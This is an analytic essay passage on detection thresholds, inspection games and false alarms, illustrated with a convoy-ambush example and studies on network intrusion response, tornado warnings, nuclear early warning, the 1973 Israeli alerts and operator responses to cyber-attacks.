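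The result on damage depends on how harm grows with the size of the change. The adversary does better with small changes when harm is proportional to the shift, as with stolen fuel. If harm grew with the square of the shift, the adversary would do better with a large change, even though it would trigger an alarm quickly.

The enemy can't make an ambush smaller in the same way, but he can ambush fewer convoys. Suppose the commander watches only the detector's flags and accepts one false alarm per 1,000 nights. An enemy who ambushes every convoy hits about three before the alarm. By rough calculation, one who ambushes a random convoy in 30 goes unnoticed for about 190 nights and hits about six. If the commander accepts only one false alarm per 10,000 nights, the first enemy hits about four convoys, while one who cuts back to one convoy in 100 hits about 20. In practice, the ambushes themselves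 would reveal the enemy sooner, unless the commander attributed them to bad luck.

### When both sides choose their moment

The covert adversary decides how much to do and never changes course. A more capable one would also choose when to start and leave. The network defender in the previous section learned its thresholds against attackers who followed fixed scripts. *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) lets the attacker adapt too.

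In their game, the attacker decides when to begin an intrusion and when to abandon it. The defender again takes protective actions in a fixed order, but now has seven, and the last blocks both the attacker and the customers. Each action taken during an intrusion raises the chance of stopping the attacker. The defender is penalized for acting when there is no intrusion and for every 30-second period in which an intrusion continues, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

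The attacker has far more information than the defender. He sees the same alerts and knows which actions the defender has taken and how many remain, while the defender sees only a weighted count of alerts, many of them set off by ordinary customers.

Hammar and Stadler prove that this game has an equilibrium, generally a mixed one. If the defender could always tell whether an intrusion was under way, neither side would need to act at random. They also prove that, under conditions they consider realistic, the attacker and defender each still have a best reply based on thresholds. The defender's thresholds still apply to the probability of an intrusion, while the attacker's apply to the probability that the defender is about to act. The attacker stays out while that probability is high, enters when it is low, and leaves if it rises too far.

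The researchers used self-play to find strategies close to the equilibrium. In each of 500 rounds, a program learned the defender's best reply to the attacker's past strategies, then the attacker's best reply to the defender's past strategies. The simulation drew its alerts from 23,000 periods of measurements on a working copy of a network.

Hammar and Stadler (2023) compare their learned defender with two fixed rules in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*. One rule acts on any alert, and the other acts once the intrusion-detection program Snort has dropped 100 packets. Both rules did worse as the attacker adapted, while the learned defender improved. Intrusions lasted an average of two periods against the learned defender and three against the Snort rule. The learned defender also blocked more of the attacker's traffic than either fixed rule, and only slightly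 more customer traffic than the Snort rule.

The difference between two periods and three is only 30 seconds, so the decline of the fixed rules matters more. The attacker had trained against the learned defender, and one who trained against the Snort rule would probably have beaten that rule by more. Acting on any alert led to the shortest intrusions, averaging close to zero, but only because this rule tended to use up all seven actions before an intrusion began. A commander who compared the rules only by intrusion length would choose this one, even though it did the most to shut out customers.

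The attacker did best when the defender put the probability of an intrusion at about 25%. One might expect 50%, where the defender is least certain. Hammar and Stadler suggest that at 50% the defender would probably use up the protective actions before the attacker had a chance to do anything. An enemy who can influence the commander's suspicion may therefore prefer a moderate level to complete trust or complete confusion. (The figure of 25% depends on the rewards in this game and wouldn't carry over to convoys.)

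Hammar and Stadler called the first version of their model simplistic because it covers only when the two sides act. During an intrusion, the attacker picks commands at random from a list and doesn't look for quieter ones, as a covert adversary would. For safety, they tested the strategies on the copy rather than on a working network. Even so, this is stronger evidence than most work in the field offers. Hammar (2024) notes in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* that researchers had previously checked provably optimal response systems only by analysis or in simulation.

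### What the enemy can see

*Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler game that isolates the effect of what the attacker knows. The attacker takes over one more computer each turn. His action sets off an alert with probability p, and background activity sets one off with probability q. The defender shuts the network down when the number of alerts reaches a threshold chosen in advance. The attacker keeps what he has taken if he leaves before the shutdown, and otherwise gets nothing.

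The threshold is the number of alerts that the defender should expect by the time the attacker has caused one of them, rounded down:

threshold = (1/p, rounded up) × (p + q − pq).

If p is 10% and q is 20%, the attacker should take ten turns on average to trigger his first alert. An alert of either kind comes on 28% of turns, so ten turns bring an average of 2.8 alerts, which is above the threshold of two. An attacker who knows the threshold and can see the count leaves when it reaches two. One who knows p and q but can't see the count has to estimate when to leave, and the paper's formula puts that at about seven turns.

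A commander shouldn't copy this threshold. Even with no attacker, background activity would produce an average of two alerts in ten turns, so the defender would keep shutting down a sound network. Galinkin and colleagues assume that such a shutdown causes a large loss, yet the formula includes neither that loss nor the loss from an attack.

Their comparison of attackers is more useful. Across 400 simulated combinations of p and q, attackers who knew everything did much better than attackers who couldn't see the alerts. Attackers who knew nothing did very poorly unless they could first practise against the defender. When the detector was good at detecting real attacks, extra background alerts had little effect on the attackers' results, so a defender may reasonably accept more false alarms in exchange for better detection.

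This suggests that a commander gains more by hiding the current level of suspicion than by hiding the rule. The fuel thief misjudged γ tenfold and lost only about a quarter of his takings. An enemy who can see the running count of alerts can go right up to the limit and then stop, so the commander should hide recent alerts, and any visible reaction to them, from the enemy.

### Random checks

Hiding the count doesn't help if the halts follow a pattern. A commander who halts the first three convoys of every ten halts the same 30% as in the equilibrium, but an enemy who learns the pattern can ambush the other seven without risk. The commander then loses 730 per ten convoys, compared with 100 in the equilibrium. Similarly, the radio traffic of American drone crews in Vietnam revealed most of their missions in advance.

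Random checks work better still if the commander can commit to them. Suppose a standing order requires the duty officer to roll a die before each convoy and halt it on a one or a two, and the enemy knows this. Each ambush now loses the enemy about 3.3 on average, so he does better not to attack. The commander loses 10 on the one convoy in three that is halted, or about 3.3 per convoy, which is a third of his loss in the equilibrium. This works only if the enemy believes the rate, so the commander should let the rate become known and keep secret only which convoys will be halted.

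A successful policy is hard to maintain because it looks wasteful. Once the enemy has given up, there are no ambushes for a halt to reveal, so the officer will be tempted to skip rolling the die. If he does and the enemy notices, the ambushes will resume. Because of this temptation, the commander loses 10 per convoy in the equilibrium, where no promise is binding.

A commander can check for deception without fully halting the plan. If a patrol can inspect the road at a loss of only 1 and always finds any ambush there, inspecting one convoy in three deters the enemy just as well as full halts would.

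| Policy | Manipulation by an enemy with enough men | Expected loss per convoy |
|---|---|---|
| Random halts, no commitment | 10% | 10 |
| Commitment to halting one convoy in three | None | 3.3 |
| Commitment to a patrol for one convoy in three | None | 0.33 |
| Detector, no commitment | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| Detector, commitment to halting on two flags in five | None | 0.2 |

A less reliable patrol has to go out more often. If it finds only half of all ambushes, it must inspect more than 60% of convoys, and if it finds fewer than 30%, even inspecting every convoy won't deter this enemy.

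Random checks also limit the covert adversary, provided that they use a different and more precise measurement. Suppose an auditor has a one in 50 chance each day of measuring the fuel tank directly, which would reveal any theft. The thief who takes 10 litres a day needs 243 days on average to take 2,430 litres, and he has only about a 1% chance of avoiding an audit for that long. His best response is to steal about 50 litres a day and accept that the ordinary alarm will catch him sooner. By rough calculation, the most he can expect to take falls from 2,430 litres to about 1,000. The audits should be random because, if they came every 50 days, he might be able to put the fuel back the night before each one.

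To set the halting rate, the commander has to know what the enemy stands to gain and lose, which is often harder to find out than the commander's own losses. Suppose the enemy gains 60 from a successful ambush instead of 30. The commander then has to halt more than 46% of convoys to deter the enemy. If the commander still halts only one in three, an enemy with enough men ambushes every convoy, and the expected loss is 70. Halting half of all convoys when a third would have been enough raises the expected loss only from 3.3 to 5. A commander who is unsure should therefore halt more often than the best estimate suggests. Some enemies lose nothing when the commander halts a manipulated plan, for example if they attack remotely and can try again the next night. No halting rate below 100% deters them, so the commander has to rely on detection.

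## False alarms and adversaries who want the halt

An enemy besieging the garrison doesn't need to ambush its convoys if he can keep them in the depot. Unlike the enemy in the inspection game, he gains when the commander halts a sound plan. He can cause such a halt, called a provoked halt, by deliberately setting off the detector. False alarms also help an enemy who does mean to attack, because a commander who has seen enough of them will no longer halt when the detector goes off.

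### Setting off the detector on purpose

Suppose the enemy learns to trigger the detector by spreading rumours of armed men near the road. The detector already flags 5% of sound convoys. If the enemy triggers it for 20% of the rest, the false-alarm rate rises to 24%. The detector still flags 90% of manipulated plans, so the likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 18 to 90/24, or 3.75. A flag now raises the probability of manipulation from 2% to only about 7%. That is below the halting threshold of 10%, so the commander should send the trucks.

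| Share of unflagged sound convoys for which the enemy triggers a flag | False-alarm rate | Probability of manipulation after a flag | Best response to a flag | Total loss over 1,000 convoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 27% | Halt | 870 |
| 5% | 10% | 16% | Halt | 1,340 |
| 10% | 15% | 11% | Halt | 1,800 |
| 20% | 24% | 7% | Comply | 2,000 |

The commander's best response changes from halting on flags to ignoring them when the enemy's share reaches about 12%. An enemy who wants delays should stay just below that share, where he can provoke about 113 halts per thousand convoys from a commander who is reasoning correctly. An enemy who wants the commander to ignore the detector should go above it. Once the commander ignores flags, the loss is 2,000, the same as with no detector, and more false alarms don't increase it. A commander who still halts on every flag at a 20% share makes 235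 needless halts and has a total loss of about 2,730.

The false alarms also let the enemy carry out more real ambushes. With a false-alarm rate of 24%, an enemy with enough men can ambush about 2.9% of convoys before a flag justifies a halt, up from about 0.6% with the original detector. The commander's expected loss in equilibrium rises from about 0.6 to 2.9 per convoy.

The commander will probably notice the change, since the detector now flags about 25% of convoys instead of 7%. But a wave of real ambushes could cause the same rise. To tell which, the commander can send a patrol to search the road after each flag. If the enemy is mostly triggering false alarms, an accurate patrol will find an ambush on about one flagged night in 14. If real ambushes explain the increase, the patrol will find one on more than four flagged nights in five.

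A second detector that the enemy can't trigger would recover most of the loss. If holding for a second check adds 1 to the loss, as before, holding every flagged convoy brings the total to about 910 instead of 2,000. The enemy can still provoke a hold whenever he likes, but each hold adds much less than a halt would.

### Orders that people stop obeying

Alarms can lose credibility even when no enemy is involved. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) describes a game between an authority and a person in a building. The authority receives a signal, for example from a smoke detector, that is correct with a known probability, and then either orders an evacuation or does nothing. The person sees the order but not the signal, and either leaves or stays.

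An evacuee who stays during a real threat loses d. One who leaves loses w, mainly in working time, and still has a small chance p of suffering the harm. The authority puts its own values on both losses, and giving the order also costs it something. The evacuee should leave if the probability of a threat, given the order, is above

w / ((1 − p)d).

This is the halting threshold with the evacuee's losses filled in.

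When leaving is worse for the evacuee than for the authority, the authority may want the building empty even after a reassuring signal. If the evacuee always obeyed, the authority would order an evacuation every time. The evacuee would then learn nothing from the order, and would stay unless already worried enough to leave. In equilibrium, the authority always gives the order after a threatening signal and sometimes after a reassuring one, and the evacuee obeys only some of the orders.

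Rigos and his co-authors illustrate this with a detector that is right 80% of the time, but their figures don't produce the effect. They set the harm at $1.5 million, the evacuee's lost day at $200 and the prior probability of a threat at 0.05%. With these figures, the evacuee leaves whenever the probability of a threat is above about 0.013%. The prior is already higher than that, and an order can only raise the probability, so the evacuee always leaves.

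The model does work as intended if the lost day is worth $1,000, which raises the threshold to about 0.067%. The evacuee then obeys about 9% of orders if the detector is 70% accurate, 23% at 80%, and all of them at 90%. At 90%, the authority trusts a reassuring signal enough not to give the order, so the evacuee knows that every order follows a threatening signal.

To restore the credibility of orders, Rigos and colleagues recommend better detection and advise authorities to announce drills in advance so that people don't mistake them for warnings. Making orders more burdensome to give would also restore credibility, but wastefully. A warning staff could lose credibility with a commander in much the same way if its superiors blame it for every ambush but never for a late convoy. The staff would issue warnings on weak evidence, and the commander would learn to discount them.

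However, the game does not model past events, including false alarms. The evacuee disobeys because of what he knows about the authority's motives. Whether people respond less after false alarms has to be tested by observation.

### Do people respond less after false alarms?

Much of the evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties across the country from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings had been false, other things being equal. That would happen if people there ignored warnings, but casualty figures don't show whether they did.

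Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of the event what they had done. The actual share of false alarms in a county predicted whether residents took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This weakens the cry-wolf explanation, in which people respond less because they have noticed the false alarms. Some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result.

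A larger set of surveys found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned about 4,160 adults in the southeastern states. Neither the number of warnings in a county nor the share that were false predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to act. But the false alarm rate in these counties averaged about 87%, and for about 30% of respondents it was 100%. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about places where most warnings are true.

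Earlier research on hurricanes and floods mostly found no cry-wolf effect either, according to the review by Trainor and colleagues. In an experiment on winter weather by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, lowering the rate of false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. Giving the probability of bad weather along with the warning did help, as Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports. So the effect may exist for tornadoes, but it is smaller and less general than the fable suggests.

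These studies can't establish how a commander would behave, because a household hears a few warnings a year and loses little by sheltering for half an hour, while a commander sees every flag and has to answer for every late convoy. A weaker response is also not always a mistake, since the commander is right to ignore flags once the enemy has pushed the false-alarm rate to 24%.

Lim and colleagues cite laboratory work in which people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was. A commander who did the same would halt too rarely. Because 27% of the original detector's flags are true, the commander would halt on only 27% of them. The expected loss per flagged convoy would be about 22, compared with 10 for halting every time. A detector that displayed the halting threshold beside the probability might help prevent this.

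### When the halt does the damage

A halt can serve the enemy even when he really has manipulated the plan. *The Disbanding Attack* (Al-Hashimi, Oza and colleagues, 2019) studies platoons, groups of automated vehicles that follow one another closely. The attacker interferes with one platoon so that its drivers take control. The drivers brake, as they should, and may well avoid a crash. But the vehicles behind them have to slow down too, and the disturbance travels back through platoons the attacker never touched.

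In a simulation of 20 platoons with ten vehicles each, human drivers took over the leading platoon. Vehicles farther back came to a complete stop, and traffic took ten minutes to recover. With 80 platoons, recovery took 43 minutes. In some simulations, vehicles in the other platoons collided despite having automatic collision avoidance.

Taking over in response to an attack is usually safe for the driver, but the people it harms are in other vehicles. A driver who considers only the danger to his own car will therefore take over too readily. Nobody had counted the driver's intervention as a weakness, because it looks like the safe response.

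In the threshold formula, this kind of attack raises R, the loss from halting a manipulated plan. Suppose that halting the supply trucks after an enemy attempt would block the only road and trap the ambulances behind them, raising the loss from 10 to 80. The halt would then save only 20, and the threshold would rise from 10% to 33%. A flag indicating a 27% probability of manipulation would no longer justify halting.

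Making the halt less harmful is often easier than preventing the enemy from provoking it. Al-Hashimi and colleagues designed a method that makes the vehicles behind a disbanded platoon slow gradually instead of braking hard. They simulated the loss of one platoon out of ten under six combinations of vehicle spacing and response time. Collisions occurred in five of the six with the ordinary controls and in two with the new method. These results depend on a formula that stands in for human drivers. When the researchers ran the attack on nine small robots, the ordinary controls produced sudden braking but no collisions.

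### Rare errors over many alarms

Each false alarm may be unlikely to cause a disaster, but many of them together can make one likely. Suppose that one needless halt in 100 causes a disaster, perhaps because the garrison runs out of ammunition that night. With 49 needless halts over 1,000 convoys, the chance of at least one disaster is about 39%. If the enemy causes enough false alarms to raise the number of needless halts to 235, that chance rises to about 90%.

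Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, use the same reasoning for false alarms that might lead the United States or Russia to launch nuclear missiles. They treat the alarms as a Poisson process, which means that alarms arrive independently at a constant average rate. If the rate is x per year, the chance of at least one in t years is

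1 − e^(−xt).

They then draw a fault tree, a diagram of the ways an alarm could lead to war. When several conditions must all hold, such as an alarm reaching the president and the president deciding to launch, the model multiplies the rate of alarms by the probability of each condition. When any one of several events would be enough, it adds their rates.

In one branch of the tree, the outcome depends heavily on how long leaders have to decide. From 1977 to 1983, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) held between 43 and 255 low-level conferences a year about possible missile launches, an average of about 143. Staff usually identified the cause within minutes. If that takes y minutes on average and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that an alarm is still unexplained when time runs out is e^(−w/y).

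In *Appendix and Supplement*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimate that an alarm takes around three and a half minutes to resolve on average. At the average rate, one country would have about eight alarms in a three-week crisis. If leaders had 20 minutes to decide, there would be only about a 3% chance that any of them would last longer than that. If leaders had three minutes, as they might with a missile from a nearby submarine, three or four would. In the full model, the risk of war falls by about two-thirds if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts.

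The model's median estimate of the risk of war is 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. Over fifty years at a constant rate, the median implies a 36% chance of war, and the ends of the interval imply 1% and 97%. The model shows how a small annual risk accumulates, but the interval is too wide to establish whether the risk is small.

The least certain figure is the chance that leaders would launch after the most serious kind of false alarm. Barrett and colleagues know of one such alarm, in 1995, when Russian leaders considered an immediate nuclear response to a Norwegian research rocket and decided against it. From that case, the researchers infer an average launch probability of one in three for calm periods. They found no such case during a crisis, so they assume an average of one in two for crises. Both figures mostly reflect how little anyone knows, and the researchers warn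 readers to give less weight to particular numbers than to the overall pattern.

### A sensor that goes silent

NORAD worried that saboteurs might have caused an unexplained sensor failure, so in a nuclear crisis it treated an outage as a positive sign of attack, according to Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote. Under similar Russian doctrine, an attack on key parts of the warning system during a crisis could count as the start of a first strike. Barrett and colleagues include this in their model by letting a low-level alarm count as a serious one if nobody explains it in time during a crisis.

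The reasoning is sound within limits, because an attacker has good reason to blind the defender first. Suppose a roadside sensor fails by accident on 2% of nights, and an enemy planning an ambush cuts its wire half the time. An outage then has a likelihood ratio of about 25, which makes it better evidence than a flag from the detector. It raises the probability of an ambush from 2% to about 34%, so the commander should halt.

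But cutting a wire is easier than fooling a detector. If the enemy also cuts it on one sound night in ten, the probability of an ambush after an outage is only about 8%, and the commander should send the trucks. Always ignoring outages would also be unsafe, because the enemy could then cut the wire before every ambush, which would bring that probability back up to about 15%.

NORAD's procedure had another weakness in a crisis. It gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. High tension could itself count as a positive sign from intelligence, so one false alarm from a satellite might then have been enough for high confidence. The rule treated the crisis as a second sighting of the missiles, when it should only have raised the prior probability of an attack.

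An adversary could exploit this by choosing when to act. Barrett and his co-authors assume that false alarms arrive at random and that terrorists don't time an attack to coincide with a crisis, though they concede that this may be wrong. On their most likely figures, a crisis is under way only about 0.1% of the time, so a random alarm would rarely fall in one, but someone who wanted to provoke a launch could wait for one. The model puts the danger from terrorists at no more than a tenth of that from ordinary false alarms, an estimate that depends heavily on the assumption that terrorists don't wait for a crisis.

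### Israel's two alerts in 1973

In the spring of 1973, Israel received warnings that Egypt would attack in May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, took the warnings more seriously and put the army on higher alert, code-named Blue-White, which lasted into August. No attack came. Estimates of the alert's cost range from about $10 million to $35 million, perhaps because they don't all cover the same measures, and none is reliable enough to use in a calculation.

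Egypt and Syria massed their forces again that autumn. This time Israel did not mobilise its reserves until the morning of 6 October, after a last-minute warning from an Egyptian source. The Jewish Chronicle's *Yom Kippur War 50 Years On* reports that Prime Minister Golda Meir and Defence Minister Moshe Dayan ruled out a pre-emptive air strike that morning so that nobody could doubt who had started the war. Egyptian and Syrian forces attacked at 2 p.m. that day.

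Many accounts connect the two alerts. Zeira had been right in the spring and Elazar apparently wrong, so in October Zeira's reassurance carried more weight and another costly alert was harder to justify. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had also threatened war several times without starting one, and Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War* has a section headed "Sadat Cries Wolf". It is less clear whether he meant to make Israel less responsive to warnings. He may have planned a real attack in May and postponed it. If he postponed it because Israel was ready, the spring alert succeeded, even though it looked like a false alarm.

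The late mobilisation can also be explained without the spring alert. *Interlude Complacent Alert* attributes it to overconfidence, a fear that calling up all the reserves would lead to escalation, and a belief that the Arab armies were only holding a large exercise. The fear of escalation was a reasonable argument for a higher threshold for mobilising, since a needless mobilisation might have started the war it was meant to guard against.

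Historians also disagree about how much surprise mattered. Mosaic's *No Surprise* (2023) argues, against Michael Doran's essay *Hidden Calculation Behind Yom Kippur War*, that surprise and the deception that created it made the attack extraordinarily successful. If surprise mattered less, then anything that dulled Israel's response to warnings also mattered less.

The intelligence analysts' views are evidence against a simple cry-wolf explanation. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria for Israeli military intelligence thought that war was certain or highly likely. They had also lived through the spring alert, yet they still took the new signs seriously. The leaders never learned of the analysts' views because they received only the agency's single official estimate.

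One false alarm also shouldn't have changed the estimated chance of war very much. Under the rule that Barrett and his co-authors apply to the Norwegian rocket, someone with no idea how often such warnings precede a war would put the chance at one in two, then lower it to one in three after one false alarm and one in five after three. At one in five, mobilising is still the better choice unless a needless mobilisation wastes more than a quarter of what a justified one saves. Israel's leaders could have given every earlier false alarm its full weight and still had good reason to call up the reserves several days sooner.

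## How people hesitate, and why

A commander can know the right threshold, have evidence that passes it, and still not order the halt. The commander may be hesitating, as Petrov did in the seconds he spent staring at his screen, or may be waiting for more evidence that is worth the delay. An observer can't easily tell which, because in both cases the commander hasn't acted.

### Evidence building up to a boundary

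Psychologists often describe slow or hasty choices with the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in the 1970s to explain how people recognise things they have seen before. In this model, a running total of evidence starts at zero. It tends to rise if the plan is manipulated and to fall if the plan is sound, but it also moves randomly. The person halts the plan when the total reaches an upper boundary, a, and complies when it reaches a lower boundary, −a.

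The drift-diffusion model is a continuous version of Wald's sequential test. The boundaries in Wald's test follow from the losses, but in the drift-diffusion model they differ from person to person, and researchers infer them from how quickly and accurately someone chooses.

Let v be the drift, the average speed at which the total moves towards the correct boundary, and let the random movement have a standard deviation of 1 over one unit of time. The chance of reaching the wrong boundary is then

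chance of a mistake = 1 / (1 + e^(2va)).

The total finishes at the correct boundary or the wrong one, so on average it has moved a × (1 − 2 × chance of a mistake) in the correct direction. Dividing by the drift gives the time this takes:

average time = a × (1 − 2 × chance of a mistake) / v.

Suppose the convoy commander's suspicion is exactly at the 10% threshold and more reports are coming in. The drift is 0.5 per quarter-hour, and each quarter-hour of delay loses 0.5. There is a 90% chance that the plan is sound, in which case a mistake wastes 10, and a 10% chance that it has been manipulated, in which case a mistake wastes 90. The expected waste is therefore 18 times the chance of a mistake.

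| Boundary | Chance of a mistake | Average time (minutes) | Loss from mistakes | Loss from delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 14 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 12% | 46 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 5% | 81 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2% | 116 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 179 | 0.04 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The best boundary is about 2.6, which leads to a decision in 67 minutes on average. A commander with a boundary of 6 almost never makes a mistake but takes three hours, and does worse overall than one who decides in 15 minutes and is wrong more than a quarter of the time. Most of those three hours are hesitation, because the evidence gained during that time isn't worth the delay.

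People can also be slow because their evidence is poor. If the reports carry no information, the drift is zero and the total moves at random until it reaches a boundary, so the decision is no better than a coin toss. With a boundary of 3, the decision takes two and a quarter hours on average.

So a person who is slow but accurate probably has a high boundary, while one who is slow and often wrong probably has weak evidence. Telling a commander to hurry may help if the boundary is too high. If the evidence is weak, it only produces mistakes sooner. (Psychologists have mostly tested the model on choices that take a second or two, so applying it to an hour in a command post is an analogy.)

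### Officers with a sentinel

Military operators normally train to trust their equipment. *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) studied how they respond when an enemy may have interfered with it. In the study, 32 air-force officers went through eight simulated missions with an unmanned ground vehicle. An automatic aid called a sentinel could alert them to cyber-attacks, but in some missions it raised a false alarm, and in others it missed a real attack.

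The researchers took their concept of suspicion from *The construct of suspicion*, a review by Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield. It defines suspicion as the combination of uncertainty, extra mental effort (such as thinking up other explanations for a discrepancy) and a belief that someone may mean harm. Suspicion therefore differs from a probability estimate, and a commander who puts the chance of manipulation at 27% and has stopped thinking about it does not meet the definition.

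An alert by itself did not make the officers more suspicious, but an attack combined with an alert did, and so did an attack that the sentinel missed. *Operator Suspicion and Decision Responses to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Ground Vehicle Systems* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2017) describes the alert as a catalyst because it prompted officers to look for more information, and what they found sometimes made them suspicious. Looking for more information is a sensible response to a warning, and it amounts to a hold.

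Gay and colleagues classed 95.3% of the officers' responses to false alarms as highly desirable. When the sentinel missed an attack, the officers took longer and their decisions varied much more. They classed 17.2% of those responses as less desirable and another 21.9% as over-reliance on the system. The percentages match 61, 11 and 14 responses out of 64, so each condition probably combined two missions for all 32 officers. Without an alert to prompt a check, an operator has to decide alone that something needs checking, and about one response in five suggests that the officer didn't.

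Officers who were more suspicious made worse decisions and took longer to make them. In the drift-diffusion model, this looks more like weak evidence than a high boundary, because a high boundary would have made the slow decisions better. Suspicion may not have caused the mistakes, since ambiguous evidence in a mission would make officers more suspicious, slower and more likely to make mistakes. Suspicion is also linked to slowness partly by definition, because Bobko and colleagues include extra mental effort in their definition of suspicion.

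The result on timing is not entirely clear either. Gay's doctoral dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time. Read literally, that means suspicious officers responded faster, the opposite of the 2019 finding. The two would agree if the dissertation gave quick responses a higher time score, but that is a guess.

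The same research group then planned an experiment with drones. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a scenario in which a pilot searches enemy territory for wounded soldiers while malicious software alters the drone's route. The attacker may also falsify the pilot's display so that the drone appears to be on course. The sentinel runs on a separate computer. For some responses, it predicts how much of the system will work afterwards and how many minutes recovery will take, each with a margin of error. In half the scenarios, it also reports how often such attacks have happened before, which gives the pilot something like a prior.

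The twelve scenarios in this plan cover four combinations, attack or no attack with alert or no alert, three times each. The sentinel therefore alerts the pilot in half of the attacked missions and half of the safe ones, which gives its alerts a likelihood ratio of 1. A pilot who worked this out would be right to ignore them. This balance makes the four combinations easy to compare, but it can't show how people would treat a detector as good as the convoy's, whose flags have a ratio of 18. The 2019 missions may have had the same balance.

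### Drivers who noticed and drove on

People may also see that something is wrong and still not intervene. In *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, Aliebrahimi (2022) tested 20 drivers in a simulated car that steered itself and kept its own speed. They were told to monitor the road and take over if necessary, and did not know that the study concerned cyber-attacks. Each driver made four drives of about four minutes, in random order, with a different attack near the end of each.

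| Attack | Drivers who noticed (of 20) | Drivers who stopped (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| A flashing light hid the road and blinded the car's sensors | 19 | 13 |
| The car ignored a stop sign with stickers on it | 15 | 10 |
| The instrument panel kept going dark | 19 | 0 |
| Traffic lights changed every two seconds | 19 | 14 |

In total, drivers noticed the attack in 72 of 80 drives, but they stopped the car in only 32 of those 72. Including the drives in which they didn't notice the attack, they stopped in 37. Aliebrahimi treats stopping as the safest response to all four attacks, because an attacker had compromised the car or the road signals around it.

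But the pattern suggests that the drivers were weighing the harm they could foresee. Everyone knows that running a red light can cause a crash. A dark instrument panel might mean that an intruder can reach the brakes, but most people would first suspect a loose connection, and the car was still driving normally. In terms of the threshold formula, these drivers had a low estimate of D, the loss from continuing. It isn't obvious that they were wrong to drive on, and it's even less obvious that they were hesitating.

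The response to the flashing light is harder to excuse. Seven drivers noticed the light but let the car continue, although they repeatedly lost sight of the road. After about 30 seconds, the car would hit a road worker unless the driver stopped it.

The study is also weaker evidence about noticing attacks than its totals suggest. Drivers counted as aware if, after the drive, they picked the right multiple-choice answer, such as "Physical change of stop sign". They could have picked it by guessing, or because they noticed the stickers without suspecting an attack. After the first drive or two, participants also had reason to expect something odd. Three of the five drivers who missed the stickers stopped anyway, presumably because they had seen a stop sign.

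Drivers who knew more about cyber-security terms remembered more of what had been on the road. This doesn't show that teaching people those terms would make them stop sooner.

### Pilots and a false needle

*Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which pilots faced a decision with a right and a wrong answer. Twenty-two pilots flew approaches to Munich airport by hand in a simulator. The procedure required a left turn 3.8 nautical miles before a radio beacon. For half the pilots, the researchers manipulated the beacon so that the needle on the instrument panel swung round 8 miles out, as it normally does when an aircraft passes over the beacon. A pilot who believed the needle would think he had missed the turn.

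Each pilot flew the two test approaches, one with a warning and one without. In the warning, air traffic control said that the aircraft might be under cyber-attack and that security rules forbade further radio contact. The pilots then knew there might be a problem, but not where, and couldn't ask. They could still check the needle against other beacons or descend below the clouds and look.

| | Warning | No warning |
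|---|---|---|
| Beacon manipulated | 3 of 10 approaches failed | 6 of 10 failed |
| Beacon sound | 3 of 11 failed | 0 of 11 failed |

Pilots failed 9 of the 20 attacked approaches and 3 of the 22 others. The researchers had designed the attack to succeed about half the time, so the 45% failure rate doesn't show how often a real attack would succeed. Without a warning, more than half of the pilots under attack decided that they had overshot the beacon and turned at once. They followed the false instrument reading without hesitating because it had a familiar explanation.

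Gontar and colleagues explain such errors with a model of how people detect deception. A person first notices that something doesn't fit, then thinks of possible explanations, tests each one, and combines those that hold up into an overall judgement. The pilots noticed the needle but did not consider an attack as an explanation. In Bayesian terms, they gave an attack a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

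A warning prompts pilots to consider an attack as a possible explanation. When there was an attack, the warning cut failures from six to three. But it also caused three pilots with a good beacon to turn at the wrong point, so the total was six with or without a warning. If these rates held in general, warnings would reduce errors only when at least 48% of them were true. The numbers are much too small to rely on, and neither effect was statistically significant.

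Other measurements suggest how a warning can help or harm pilots. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, pilots rated an ordinary approach at 24 on average and an attack without warning at 49. A correct warning lowered the rating for an attack to 42, while a false warning raised the rating for an ordinary approach to 37. In the 25 seconds after an attack began, unwarned pilots gave about 35% of their attention to the basic flying instruments, compared with 60% on a normal approach. A false warning reduced attention to those instruments on a normal approach to 39%. A pilot who investigates during a hold may be neglecting the aircraft, and a commander should count that among the losses from holding.

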